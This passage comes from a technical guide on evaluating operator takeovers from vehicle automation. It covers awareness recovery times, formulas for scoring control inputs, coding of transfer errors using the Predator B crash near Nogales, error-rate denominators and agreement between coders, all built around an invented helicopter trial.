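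*Understanding drivers' situation awareness in highly automated driving* (2025) gave 39 people 3 seconds, 10 seconds or as long as they wanted to take in a traffic scene. Those who could choose took 10 to 13 seconds on average, depending on the scene. SAGAT scores were highest with 10 seconds, but people's ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly between 10 seconds and free viewing. Some people may have stopped looking too early because they felt they had seen enough. Letting operators say when they are ready is therefore a poor substitute for freezing at scripted delays.

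None of these times should become a default for military operators. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of 34 studies, lists 23 factors that influence awareness at a takeover in cars alone.

### Separate curves for each level of awareness

A pilot can see another aircraft before they can judge where it is going. Similarly, viewers of the motorway traffic clips had to find the cars before they could track how fast each was moving. However, relative speed is only part of projection, and the viewers were not asked to predict what would happen next.

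Suppose the invented helicopter's perception curve has a time constant of 8 seconds and its projection curve has one of 25 seconds, with the same *A* and *B* as before. Perception comes within 0.05 of its baseline after 17 seconds and projection after 52. A single curve fitted to both would give an intermediate time that is wrong for both. It would also hide the most useful result for a designer, that a display of predicted flight paths might help more than a better map.

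The trial collects too few answers to estimate these times well. Of its four queries, one tests perception, one tests comprehension and two test projection. There are therefore only 24 perception answers per delay, with a sampling error of about ±0.20 at 5 seconds. If projection matters most to a programme, its trials should include more projection queries.

Tan and Zhang's results show that scoring each level of awareness separately can produce inconsistent patterns. Their drivers played a phone game until a request to take control came 6 to 60 seconds before a motorway exit. The video froze when they chose to take over. Perception accuracy rose from 60% with a 6-second warning to 84% with 16 seconds, then stayed roughly constant. Comprehension and projection showed no clear plateau, and comprehension was lower with a 60-second warning (56%) than with a 6-second one (64%).

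These results do not establish that long warnings reduce comprehension. Each warning time had its own road scene, and some scenes may have been harder than others. The drivers also decided when to take over, so those given a 60-second warning did not necessarily spend 60 seconds looking at the road. The analysis also left out 35 takeovers in which the driver missed the exit, which probably removed some of the least aware drivers.

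### When the curve does not fit

**Some operators never recover.** Suppose a fifth of the pilots stay at 0.45 while the rest follow the invented curve. The group's accuracy then levels off at 0.77 instead of 0.85, and comes within 0.05 of that lower plateau after 28 seconds. Including the pilots who never recover therefore shortens the estimated recovery time. Comparing the group with a separate baseline of 0.85 reveals the problem, because its accuracy never comes within 0.05 of that baseline. The evaluators should also look for pilots who score badly at both 40 and 80 seconds.

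**Some operators were aware before the transfer.** A pilot who has been watching closely may start at 0.83 and stay there. If *A* is already within the margin of the baseline, the recovery time is zero and the data contain almost no information about *T*. Fitting software may still produce an estimate of *T*, which the evaluators should ignore.

**Accuracy may fall before it rises.** *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) found that 30 drivers on public roads responded to takeover requests by looking away from the road towards the instrument cluster. A pilot who was watching the other aircraft may likewise lose track of it while reading the takeover message. The exponential curve can't dip, so fitting it would hide the loss. If the points show a dip, the evaluators should report them without the curve.

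Even a good fit describes the group average, not each pilot. A pilot usually either has or hasn't noticed the other aircraft, so the answer to that query changes from wrong to right at some moment. An average of 0.74 at 20 seconds can mean that every pilot knows about three quarters of the situation, or that most know nearly everything and a few know very little. These two cases need different remedies, and the spread of scores at each delay helps to distinguish them.

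### Control without understanding

In the rehearsal for the helicopter trial, the median pilot made a first deliberate input 2.75 seconds after the request. Accuracy on the queries comes within 0.05 of its baseline about 31 seconds after the pilot takes control. In that time, the helicopter flies about 1.2 kilometres under a pilot who may not fully understand the situation. When the 8-second time budget runs out, a pilot who took control at 3 seconds answers 56% of the queries correctly.

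The driving studies suggest a similar but shorter gap, between the 2.72-second average that Liang and colleagues cite and the 7 to 12 seconds viewers needed to take in the layout of the traffic. These figures come from different people doing different tasks, so the gap is only a rough estimate.

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes how drivers can behave during this interval. In simulators, 97 drivers resumed control after activities such as reading, eating or playing Tetris on a phone. Drivers using a phone often took over quickly but kept using it as they started to drive. Few drivers checked their mirrors after the request to take over. The evidence of awareness came mainly from behaviour and self-ratings, so the study can't establish what the drivers knew.

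Incomplete awareness does not always lead to a bad decision. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, had 32 people watch clips that sometimes ended just short of a stationary car. Viewers chose an action and rated the danger, then rebuilt the scene. When a car blocked the left lane, 90 responses were to swerve right and 4 to swerve left. Yet in 31% of those 90 correct responses, the viewer did not place a nearby car in the left lane when rebuilding the scene. They may have forgotten it while choosing an action and rating the danger.

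The helicopter's evaluators therefore need to know which facts the pilot is missing during the interval. A pilot can still turn safely without knowing the distance to an aircraft far behind, but may not be able to without knowing which side is clear. Accuracy on the safe-turn query at 5 seconds is more relevant to the first manoeuvre than overall recovery time.

Asking pilots to take over earlier could let them recover some awareness before they take control, but only if they spend the extra time looking. The drivers in the British study had 30 seconds and were told to take over when they felt ready and safe, and many still hurried. A trial can test an earlier request by measuring accuracy from both the request and the moment the pilot takes control. If pilots take the stick as soon after the request as they did before, the extra warning has not reduced the time they fly without full awareness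 of the situation.

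## Scoring control inputs after a takeover

Control-input quality is how accurately, smoothly and safely an operator controls the system after a takeover, compared with a reference. It needs its own score because a pilot can respond within 2 seconds, know where every hazard is, and still swing the helicopter far past the required heading.

### Choosing a reference

Evaluators can't judge a pilot's stick movements from the log alone, because the right input depends on what the helicopter had to do. They can compare the flight with a planned path, with an expert's flight, or with one the same pilot flew manually.

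The autonomy's planned path, if it has one, is the easiest reference to obtain. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) matches a car's position at each moment to the nearest point on the automation's planned path and calculates the root-mean-square distance between them. It treats a large distance as a sign that the driver contributed more to the driving. The distance measures the driver's error only if the automation's path was right, and many takeovers happen because that path was wrong.

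Matching to the nearest point also ignores timing. A pilot who follows the planned path exactly, but 2 seconds behind schedule, would score zero error even though the helicopter is 80 metres from where it should be. Ignoring timing may be acceptable near a power line, but not near another aircraft.

An expert's response to the same takeover shows what was achievable with that helicopter and radio link. Experts may choose different turns, so evaluators should collect several expert responses and accept any response within their range. The experts shouldn't know what is coming, or the trial will compare surprised pilots with prepared ones.

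Comparing each pilot's control inputs after a takeover with the same pilot's inputs during manual flying in matched conditions separates the effect of the handoff from general skill, but it requires extra runs. In the invented trial, each pilot flies four turns manually on the training day, with the hazards in different places.

Live trials rarely produce matched conditions, but a model of manual control can provide the missing comparison. Wang and Zhou fitted a car-following model to 822 takeovers in which the driver kept following the same car for at least five seconds. Given the lead car's actual motion, the model reproduced the spacing over those five seconds with a median error of 1.34 metres for drivers excluded from the fitting. Wang and Zhou then used the model to judge the assisted driving before the takeover. A handoff trial would need to fit its model to ordinary manual driving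 instead, because fitting it to driving just after takeovers would build any harm done by the handoff into the baseline.

### The measures and their formulas

In these formulas, *y* is what the vehicle does (such as its heading), *r* is the reference at the same moment, and *u* is the control position as a share of full travel, from −1 to 1. Each window lasts *W* seconds and contains *N* logged readings, spaced Δ*t* seconds apart.

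| Measure | Formula | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square (RMS) tracking error | √(Σ(*y* − *r*)² / *N*) | Departures from the reference, with large ones counting most |
| Overshoot | Furthest *y* past the target − target | Turning, climbing or accelerating too far |
| Input reversal rate | Number of reversals / *W* | Repeated correction |
| Peak input rate | Largest abs(change in *u*) / Δ*t* | Abrupt inputs |
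| Time at the control limits | Readings with abs(*u*) ≥ 0.95 × Δ*t* | No control left in one direction |
| Settling time | Earliest time after which abs(*y* − target) ≤ *b* until the window ends | Slow or unstable recovery |
| Limit exceedance | Σ max(0, abs(*y*) − *L*) × Δ*t* | How far and how long the vehicle was beyond limit *L* |
| Minimum separation | Smallest distance between vehicle and hazard | How close the vehicle came to a collision |

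Two teams could get different answers on several of these measures unless they agree on one more setting. A reversal is a movement of at least a set size in one direction, followed by one of at least that size in the other. In the invented trial, that size is 5% of travel, the same as for a deliberate input. Peak input rate depends on the log's sampling rate. If a pilot moves the stick by 20% of its travel in a tenth of a second and holds it there, the peak rate is 200% per second in a log with ten readings a second and 20% per second in a log with one.

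The exceedance formula gives the same score, 10 degree-seconds, for 2 seconds at 5 degrees beyond a bank limit and for 10 seconds at 1 degree beyond it, so evaluators should also report the peak exceedance. The limit may also be too generous. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) cites a rule that calls a takeover unsatisfactory if the car's combined acceleration exceeds 11 metres per second squared. That is slightly more than the acceleration due to gravity and roughly the most that ordinary tyres can produce on a dry road, so a frightening takeover could still pass.

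Separation in metres doesn't account for speed, so car researchers often use time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A trial should report both, because they can move in opposite directions. If a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 6 seconds. If the driver then brakes more than 0.83 metres per second squared harder than the car ahead (the closing speed squared, divided by the gap), time to collision rises while the gap is still shrinking.

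### Settling time and the scoring window

In a hypothetical takeover, the pilot must turn from a heading of 0 degrees to 30 degrees to avoid a power line. Timing starts when the pilot's stick takes effect. An expert flew the same turn for comparison.

| Seconds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's heading | 0 | 2 | 14 | 25 | 33 | 39 | 41 | 35 | 31 | 29 | 30 |
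| Expert's heading | 0 | 3 | 15 | 26 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The pilot's heading comes within 5 degrees of the target at 6 seconds. It leaves that band at 9 seconds, peaks at 42 degrees at 11 seconds and returns to stay at 14 seconds. The settling time is 14 seconds if the heading must stay in the band and 6 seconds if first entry is enough. A rule that requires 2 continuous seconds in the band also gives 6 seconds, because the heading first stays inside for 3 seconds.

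The length of the scoring window changes nearly every result:

| Window | RMS error from target heading | RMS error from expert's heading | Overshoot | Settling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 20° | 1.5° | 3° | 6 s |
| 12 s | 18° | 5.5° | 12° | Not settled |
| 20 s | 14° | 4.7° | 12° | 14 s |
| 40 s | 10° | 3.4° | 12° | 14 s |

(The RMS errors use the two-second readings, and the last row assumes that both pilots hold 30 degrees after 20 seconds.)

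An 8-second window makes this turn look almost as good as the expert's, because it ends before most of the overshoot. A 40-second window makes the overshoot look smaller by averaging it with steady flight. The error from the target heading is large in every window because it counts the remaining turn as error, and even the expert needs time to turn.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* shows the same problem in 704 simulated takeovers, analysed in slices that start every 2 seconds. With 2-second slices, drivers' speed stabilised 10 seconds after the takeover. With 5-second slices, speed appeared stable after 2 seconds, then rose and stabilised again at 8 seconds, because the longer slices combined drivers' braking with the acceleration that followed. Steering variability stabilised at 8 seconds with either slice length. "Stabilised" means no significant difference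 from any later slice, so these times depend on the size of the study, as awareness recovery times can.

There is no standard length for the scoring window. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024) scores the 30 seconds after drivers switch off the automation, on the grounds that stabilising can take up to 40 seconds, but by that reasoning 30 seconds is too short for the slowest drivers. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had 15 drivers steer around an obstacle in an emergency. The drivers hardly steered for the first second, overshot between about 2 and 6 seconds, and were stable after that. An emergency swerve is over quickly, so its window can be shorter than one for settling back into ordinary driving.

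The scoring window should start when control passes, because starting it at the first deliberate input leaves out the period when nobody was steering. Minimum values should be compared over windows of equal length, because a longer window is more likely to contain a bad moment. Wang and Zhou compared the five seconds before disengagement with the five seconds after, and found that the median minimum time to collision fell from 12.8 to 8.7 seconds. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, so a reading at the moment of transfer would have missed the low point.

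The invented trial scores the first 20 seconds, both as a whole and in 5-second slices. It tracks minimum separation until the helicopter has passed the hazard.

### When few inputs mean no control

A pilot who never touches the stick has no reversals, no abrupt inputs and no time at the control limits. This pilot scores better than the expert on all three measures, even though the helicopter hits the power line.

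Drivers have produced a milder version of this result. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off after six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both drives, the drivers made few rapid steering corrections in the first 10 seconds after the automation switched off, and the car's position in the lane varied little. Merat and colleagues concluded that the drivers had not yet resumed control, even though they seemed to be at their steadiest. Corrections then rose sharply, and levelled off after 35 to 40 seconds.

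Over the whole manual stretch, average steering reversals and lane position did not differ significantly between the two drives. In 5-second slices, rapid corrections did differ, and drivers made more of them after the predictable switch-off. Merat and colleagues interpret this as better control, because those drivers were also paying steadier attention to the road. A trial that assumed fewer corrections were better would have ranked the two drives the wrong way round. (The slices used a different steering measure from the averages, so the slicing may not explain the whole contrast.)

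Each input measure needs to be read alongside an outcome measure. Few reversals suggest smooth control if the tracking error is small, but suggest that nobody is in control if the error is growing. Many reversals with a small error may mean that the pilot is coping only by working very hard.

Some researchers combine measures into one number. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) lists three such methods, including a Takeover Performance Score and a Takeover Performance Index. A single number makes designs easier to rank, but in a simple average, smooth steering can offset a near-collision. A combined score in a military trial should therefore cover only takeovers that stayed within the safety limits.

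### When the controls don't match the autonomy's commands

The pilot's stick may sit in the centre while the autonomy is commanding a turn. When the flight computer starts following the stick, the command jumps by the stick's position minus the autonomy's last command.

How the helicopter reacts depends on what the stick controls. Suppose the autonomy is holding a bank of 20 degrees to the right. If stick position sets the bank angle, a centred stick commands zero bank and the helicopter rolls out of its turn. If it sets the rate of roll, a centred stick commands no roll and the bank stays at 20 degrees. Mismatched controls have caused accidents, and a throttle is more prone to mismatch than a stick because it stays where the last person left it. A lever at idle can cut the power at the moment of transfer.

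To separate the effect of a mismatch from the pilot's own errors:

1. Log the autonomy's command and the stick position at every transfer, and calculate the jump.
2. Load the helicopter's state at that moment into the simulator and run it with the stick held still. This shows what the mismatch does on its own.
3. Compare that run with what happened. Suppose the bank falls from 20 to 8 degrees in the first second of both. That roll came from the mismatch. By 3 seconds the run with the stick held still is level, but the real pilot has rolled back to 35 degrees, 15 more than the turn needed. Those 15 degrees came from the pilot's inputs.
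4. Repeat some takeovers with the stick moved to match the autonomy before control passes.

The last step is necessary because the unexpected roll may have caused the overcorrection. If pilots stop overcorrecting when the controls match, the transfer mechanism needs to change rather than pilot training.

The transfer mechanism can affect scores considerably. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) describes a system that uses forces on the steering wheel to guide the driver through the transfer. Compared with a baseline group, the system cut average takeover time by 51% and 44% in two tasks, and the car's rate of turn varied significantly less. A trial that compares two stations therefore has to use the same transfer mechanism in both, unless it is testing the mechanism.

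### Aircraft, ground vehicles, vessels and supervisory systems

Most of these measures were developed for cars. A road has a lane to use as a reference, but open sky and open water do not, and other kinds of vehicles respond to their controls at very different speeds.

| System | Reference | Main input measures | Main outcome measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Planned path, height and speed | Stick reversals, time at the control limits | Tracking error, bank and speed exceedances, separation |
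| Ground vehicle | Lane, track or safe corridor | Steering reversals, peak braking rate | Distance from the centre line, time to collision |
| Vessel | Planned track and safe water | Rudder reversals, engine orders | Heading overshoot, distance off track, closest approach |
| Supervisory system | A set of acceptable routes or commands | Commands replaced or cancelled, rejected commands | Separation along the new route, time to the final command |

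Vessels need much longer windows. If a boat takes 20 seconds to start turning after the rudder moves, a 20-second window would record the operator's inputs but none of their effects. An operator who sees no response may also add more rudder, so the overshoot may appear a minute after the mistake that caused it.

In a supervisory system, the nearest equivalent of a reversal is uploading a route and then replacing it. Suppose one operator uploads a single route after 12 seconds, and another uploads three, at 6, 15 and 27 seconds. The second operator started sooner but settled on a final route 15 seconds later. Replacing a route isn't always an error, because the other aircraft may have changed course. Evaluators should check each replacement against what the operator could have known at the time, and run each discarded route in the simulator to see whether it would have been safe.

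### What Cao and colleagues found in 71 papers

Even for cars, researchers don't agree on how to calculate these scores. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 papers from January 2009 to January 2020 that reported at least one measure of timing and one of quality. The most common quality measures were variation in lane position (19 papers) and minimum time to collision (17). Eight papers counted steering reversals, and seven counted collisions.

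Definitions of takeover measures varied widely between papers. Cao and colleagues list ten end points for takeover time, with steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees and brake thresholds from 0.036% to 10% of pedal travel. Some papers measured "reaction time" until a hand touched the wheel, and others measured it until the manoeuvre started. Papers also differed in how they defined steering reversals, time to collision and variation in lane position.

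Studies also interpret the same measure differently. Liang and colleagues note in their review that Eriksson and Stanton used variation in steering angle as a sign of workload. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* uses the same measure to judge whether control has stabilised.

Cao and colleagues propose common names for quality measures and sort the measures into five groups: margins to a collision, speed and acceleration, position in the lane, steering, and braking. They leave developing a standard to later work, and Liang and colleagues still found inconsistent terms in a more recent review. A trial report should therefore print each formula with its thresholds, filters and window. Keeping the raw log is better still, because it lets others recalculate the scores.

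### The nine-scenario simulator study

Liang and colleagues' experiment with 57 drivers is a good example of scoring several aspects of a takeover separately. Drivers on a motorway with a 100 km/h limit had to take over, change lanes to pass an accident and hand control back. The nine scenarios combined three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three levels of a memory task. After exclusions, the team analysed 466 of the 513 takeovers.

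The team scored ten measures in three groups: reaction times, the driver's opinion of the takeover, and objective quality measured from the simulator log. For each measure, they trained a model that combines many decision trees to predict the score from driver characteristics such as age and experience. They then added situation awareness, spare capacity or both as predictors. The table shows how much adding each one alone reduced the prediction error. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

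| Measure | Adding awareness | Adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button | 9.2% | 2.8%* |
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2%* |
| Time to first conscious input | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Opinion: enough time | 0.3%* | 3.9%* |
| Opinion: risk of an accident | 13.0% | 25.9% |
| Opinion: satisfaction | 16.3% | 37.1% |
| Minimum time to collision | −0.8%* | 3.0%* |
| Maximum steering angle | 3.4%* | 10.0% |
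| Maximum acceleration | 0.7%* | 13.9% |
| Maximum deceleration | 2.6%* | 13.1% |

Drivers with less spare capacity generally steered, accelerated and braked harder. Two other kinds of model gave broadly the same pattern.

The results support keeping the three groups of measures separate. Drivers who rated their own takeover skill highly, were comfortable with risk and barely checked their mirrors tended to be more satisfied with their takeovers. A trial that relied on opinions might therefore give confident participants higher scores. The objective measures also differed from one another, since neither awareness nor spare capacity helped predict the minimum time to collision.

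The link between spare capacity and smooth control is harder to interpret. Heavy traffic lowers spare capacity by making the task more demanding, and it may also force a driver to brake hard because there is no gap in the next lane. The models did not include traffic density, so the link may partly reflect the effect of traffic. The study also had no reference manoeuvre for judging whether hard braking was clumsy or necessary.

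### What pilot ratings add

Two pilots can fly the same path with very different amounts of effort. Test pilots report that effort on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The pilot answers up to three questions about whether the aircraft is controllable, whether adequate performance is attainable with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. The answers narrow the rating to 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 or 10, and the pilot chooses within that range.

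Evaluators have to define "desired" and "adequate" performance in advance. For the invented turn, desired might mean settling within 5 degrees of the target in 10 seconds, and adequate within 10 degrees in 15 seconds. The pilot who settled at 14 seconds met only the adequate standard. If that was the best the pilot could do, the rating would be 5 or 6, or worse if the workload was intolerable.

Pilots' ratings can reveal problems that a tracking score would miss. *Proposed Revisions to Aeronautical Design Standard* (Blanken, Tischler and colleagues, 2019) describes flight tests of a research Black Hawk with adjustable pedal response. In one manoeuvre, the pilots turned 30 degrees, held steady for 2 seconds and turned back. In a similar hovering turn, three pilots gave worse ratings as the helicopter became very sluggish, but they marked down the most responsive setting too because the ride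 was "jerky". A score based on heading error alone might well have favoured that setting.

Ratings can also show that a numerical limit is wrong. Blanken and colleagues found that pilots rated nine of ten aircraft better than the Army's yaw criteria predicted, and they proposed much looser criteria. The U.S. Army's *Handling Qualities for Military Rotorcraft* (2023), which replaced the standard they were revising, is an obvious place to look for performance standards to adapt for a helicopter handoff trial.

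The scale is less suited to surprise takeovers. It rates the aircraft for a given task. Test pilots usually repeat the task before choosing a rating, but an operator can be surprised only once or twice. Ordinary operators also need training to use the scale consistently. In the invented trial, two test pilots who are not among the 24 pilots being tested rate each type of takeover after several attempts. After each uninterrupted takeover, the 24 pilots answer one simpler question about how hard they had to work to keep control.

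## Counting errors and failed transfers

In some of the worst takeovers, the operator makes no control inputs that can be scored, so evaluators also need to count errors. These counts are meaningful only if the trial has a written list of errors, each with a rule that coders can check against the synchronised log.

### Eight kinds of error

The list below is a working classification for the invented helicopter trial. In this trial, a pilot has effective control once the flight computer is acting on the pilot's commands and the pilot has begun a turn that will clear the power line. Another programme would set its own limits.

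| Error | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Missed request | The request appears on the screen, but the run ends with no button press and no deliberate input |
| Late takeover | The pilot responds, but gains effective control only after the 8-second time budget |
| Takeover in the wrong mode | The pilot has control, but a mode that conflicts with the manoeuvre is still on, such as height hold during a descent |
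| Unintended takeover | Control passes to the pilot without a request, and the pilot did not mean to take it |
| Premature return to automation | The pilot hands control back before the hazard is clear, or when the autonomy can't handle the situation |
| Both commanding | The pilot and the autonomy send conflicting commands for more than half a second |
| Neither commanding | The helicopter needs a command, and neither the pilot nor the autonomy sends one for more than a second |
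| Wrong action with control correctly held | The pilot has control and knows it, but gives a harmful command or leaves a control in a harmful position |

An unintended takeover can look the same in the log as a good one. If a pilot's sleeve catches the stick, the log shows a stick movement and a change of control with no request. It shows the same when a pilot sees trouble coming and deliberately takes over early, which may be the best flying in the trial. Only the pilot's callout, or a question after the run, can distinguish the two.

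One takeover can contain several errors. For example, a pilot who responds late may also leave the height hold on. Coders should record every error with its time but count the takeover only once in the overall error rate. They also need labels for runs that a safety pilot interrupted and for "cannot tell", or they will force unclear cases into whichever category seems closest.

### Who had control and who the pilot thought had it

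*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes mode confusion as a mismatch between the operator's mental model of the machine and its actual state. For control authority, a trial can record both and cross them:

| Who had control | Pilot believed "me" | Pilot believed "the autonomy" | Pilot believed "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Correct | The pilot waits for software that is no longer flying | The pilot has working controls but tries to repair the link or calls for help |
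| Autonomy | The pilot's inputs do nothing, or conflict with the software's | Correct | The pilot may take over needlessly |
| Neither | The pilot's inputs do nothing | Nobody acts until the helicopter drifts off course | Correct, and urgent |

In the invented trial, the freezes after handbacks fill in part of this table. Twelve pilots are still flying because the flight computer rejected the handback. Suppose that, when asked who has control, five of them answer "me", six answer "the autonomy" and one answers "neither". The helicopter was trimmed for level flight with nothing nearby, so it held its course in all 12 runs. The 12 pilots would score equally well on tracking error, separation and stick reversals, although seven of them did not know they were flying.

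Coders have to use what the pilot says to record who the pilot believes is flying. A pilot with both hands off the stick may think the autonomy is flying, or may know that a trimmed helicopter needs no input. If coders guess the belief from the inputs, the table will only duplicate the performance scores. Takeovers with no callout or answer belong in a separate "unknown" column.

Coders should also note what the station displayed at the time. If all six pilots who answered "the autonomy" were looking at a screen that still showed "autonomy", they had read it correctly. The survey lists missing feedback and mode changes that the user did not command among the design flaws that can cause mode confusion.

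### How serious the error was

Severity needs its own column, because the same error can end harmlessly or in a crash. The invented trial uses four levels:

| Severity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Corrected | Someone puts the error right, with at least 1 second of the time budget and 50 metres of separation to spare |
| Near miss | The transfer succeeds, but with less than one of those margins |
| Failed transfer | The pilot does not gain effective control within 8 seconds |
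| Mission or safety loss | The helicopter crashes or has to abandon its mission |

Each takeover gets the worst level that applies. A late takeover is always at least a failed transfer, even if the helicopter misses the power line. A near miss can also occur without any of the eight errors, for instance when the pilot does everything right but the request comes too late to leave much room.

The programme should fix the margins that define a near miss before the trial, because there is no agreed definition. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018) lists time-to-collision thresholds ranging from 1 to 4 seconds. Its preferred method is to have trained raters watch videos of takeovers and score them from 1 (perfect) to 10 (uncontrollable). The raters look first for a collision or loss of control,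 then for danger, then for driving errors and finally for small imprecisions. Checking for the worst faults first is a good habit for coders in any trial, because it stops a long list of minor faults from distracting them from a serious one.

### The crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone on night patrol for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The pilot had just switched control between two nearly identical consoles in the ground station.

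According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), a lever that controlled the engine on the pilot's console adjusted the camera's iris on the camera operator's console. Its middle position cut off the fuel on the pilot's console, but was the usual position on the camera operator's. When the pilot's console froze, the pilot switched to the other one without using the checklist, which includes matching the levers first. The lever on that console now controlled the engine, so its middle position cut off the fuel.

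| Time | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before 03:32:57 | The pilot's console freezes | Trigger; "neither commanding" if the aircraft needed a command and got none |
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console with the lever in the middle, and the engine loses its fuel | Wrong action with control correctly held |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears, but the lever stays where it is | The same error continues; the pilot's belief about control is now in doubt |
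| 03:35:03 | Telemetry stops, probably because the crew has shut down the ground data terminal to make the aircraft fly itself | Premature return to automation |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground | Severity: safety loss |

The return to automation was premature because the aircraft's lost-link routine commanded a climb, which the aircraft could not do without an engine. The routine also could not reopen the fuel valve.

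For about two minutes before that, the pilot had a working console. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, says a pilot who quickly diagnosed the engine failure should have been able to restart the engine. But a technician in the station recalled the pilot saying the second console had locked up too. If the technician's recollection is right, the pilot had control but believed nobody did. A trial that recorded only the flight path would have shown the aircraft losing height but not this confusion.

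The same slip had happened in July 2004, 21 months before the Nogales accident, when a Coast Guard drone very similar to the Predator B lost its engine because a change of operating position cut off the fuel. The crew restarted the engine. The two events have the same error code, but the earlier one has a lower severity. Anyone who reviewed only crashes would have missed this warning about the lever.

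Unmatched controls also made things worse on the USS *John S. McCain*. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* describes how, when the aft steering station took control, its rudder control was already set to 33 degrees left without the sailor there knowing. The rudder swung hard left and tightened the turn towards the tanker's path.

### Code first, assign blame later

FlightGlobal reported early that operator error had caused the Nogales crash, citing preliminary information from the NTSB. The final finding still begins with the pilot's failure to use the checklist, but it also cites the absence of an instructor, whose presence was a condition of letting this pilot fly. It lists repeated console lockups, inadequate maintenance and weak oversight as factors.

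The mistake had other causes. The pilot had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console has no such lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. According to the training record, the pilot had not done the handover exercises. Every fault set off the same warning tone, and the technician took it for the loss of a satellite link.

None of this changes the codes in the table. If coders had to choose between "operator error" and "machine error" at 03:32:57, two careful coders could easily disagree about responsibility, and it would look as if they disagreed about what happened.

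People with a stake in the result also have a reason to favour one choice. In an interview with ITEA (2023), an association for test professionals, a former Army reliability analyst recalled that contractors and programme managers blamed every reliability failure on the testers or the soldiers. Some military scoring rules exclude malfunctions caused by not following operating procedures, and under such a rule Nogales would not count as a failure.

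Naujoks and colleagues rate the driver and the car together. If a short time budget forces a driver to brake hard, raters still code that as an error. It would be unfair to blame the driver for such errors, so a trial report should call them "transfer errors". Once the codes are final, a separate group can look for causes and test remedies. After the Nogales crash, one proposed remedy was to block the transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles disagreed.

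### Choosing a denominator

Suppose that a coder finds errors in 14 of the invented trial's 288 takeovers. Nine of the 24 pilots made at least one, and four of the errors were premature returns to automation. The same data give very different rates:

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 14 / 288 | 4.9% | The mix of easy and hard takeovers |
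| Pilots | 9 / 24 | 38% | How many takeovers each pilot performs |
| Opportunities (premature returns only) | 4 / 168 | 2.4% | What counts as an opportunity |
| Flying hours | 14 / 69 | 0.2 per hour | How often the script triggers a takeover |

The rate per takeover is usually the most useful, but it depends on the script. If five of the errors came in the 24 first takeovers and nine in the 264 later ones, the rates are 21% and 3.4%. Adding practised takeovers to the script would lower the overall rate without making the system safer.

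The error rate per pilot rises with the length of the trial, since a pilot who performs 24 takeovers has twice as many chances to make a mistake as one who performs 12. It is still worth reporting, because 14 errors by one pilot would suggest a different problem from 14 errors by 14 pilots.

When an error can't happen in every run, its rate should be based on the number of opportunities for it. Pilots hand control back only after the 168 uninterrupted takeovers, so dividing premature returns by all 288 would make them look rarer than they are.

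The trial's hourly error rate is almost useless for predicting the rate in service, because the trial packs 12 takeovers into less than three hours. If the helicopter needs one takeover every ten hours in service and pilots make errors at the same rate per takeover, they will make one error in about 200 hours, compared with one in five hours during the trial.

The Nogales crash shows how hard it can be to find the right denominator after an accident. It happened on the aircraft's 118th flight, after 1,217 airframe hours, and a log listed 16 console lockups since December 2005. One crash is 0.8% of flights, 0.8 per 1,000 hours or about 6% of lockups, but with a single event all three rates are very uncertain. The best denominator for this error would be the number of times a crew switched consoles in flight, which the NTSB does not give. Lockups are a poor substitute because two of them happened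 on the ground just before the last flight.

### When two coders disagree

In blind double coding, two people code every takeover without seeing each other's codes or anything else that might sway them. Naujoks and colleagues blurred the videos so that raters could not see what the driver had been doing before the takeover. In the invented trial, the coders don't know who the pilot is or whether the takeover was the pilot's first. Software assigns the severity levels that depend only on time or distance.

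Suppose that the two coders produce these results:

| | Coder B: error | Coder B: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: error** | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| **Coder A: clean** | 6 | 268 | 274 |
| **Total** | 14 | 274 | 288 |

They agree on 276 of the 288 takeovers, or 96%, and both report an error rate of 4.9%. Comparing their totals would not reveal that they often marked different takeovers. Of the 20 takeovers that at least one of them marked, both marked only 8.

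Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If each coder marked 14 takeovers at random, they would still agree on 90.75% of the 288, nearly always because both had marked a takeover as clean. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

κ = (0.9583 − 0.9075) / (1 − 0.9075) ≈ 0.55

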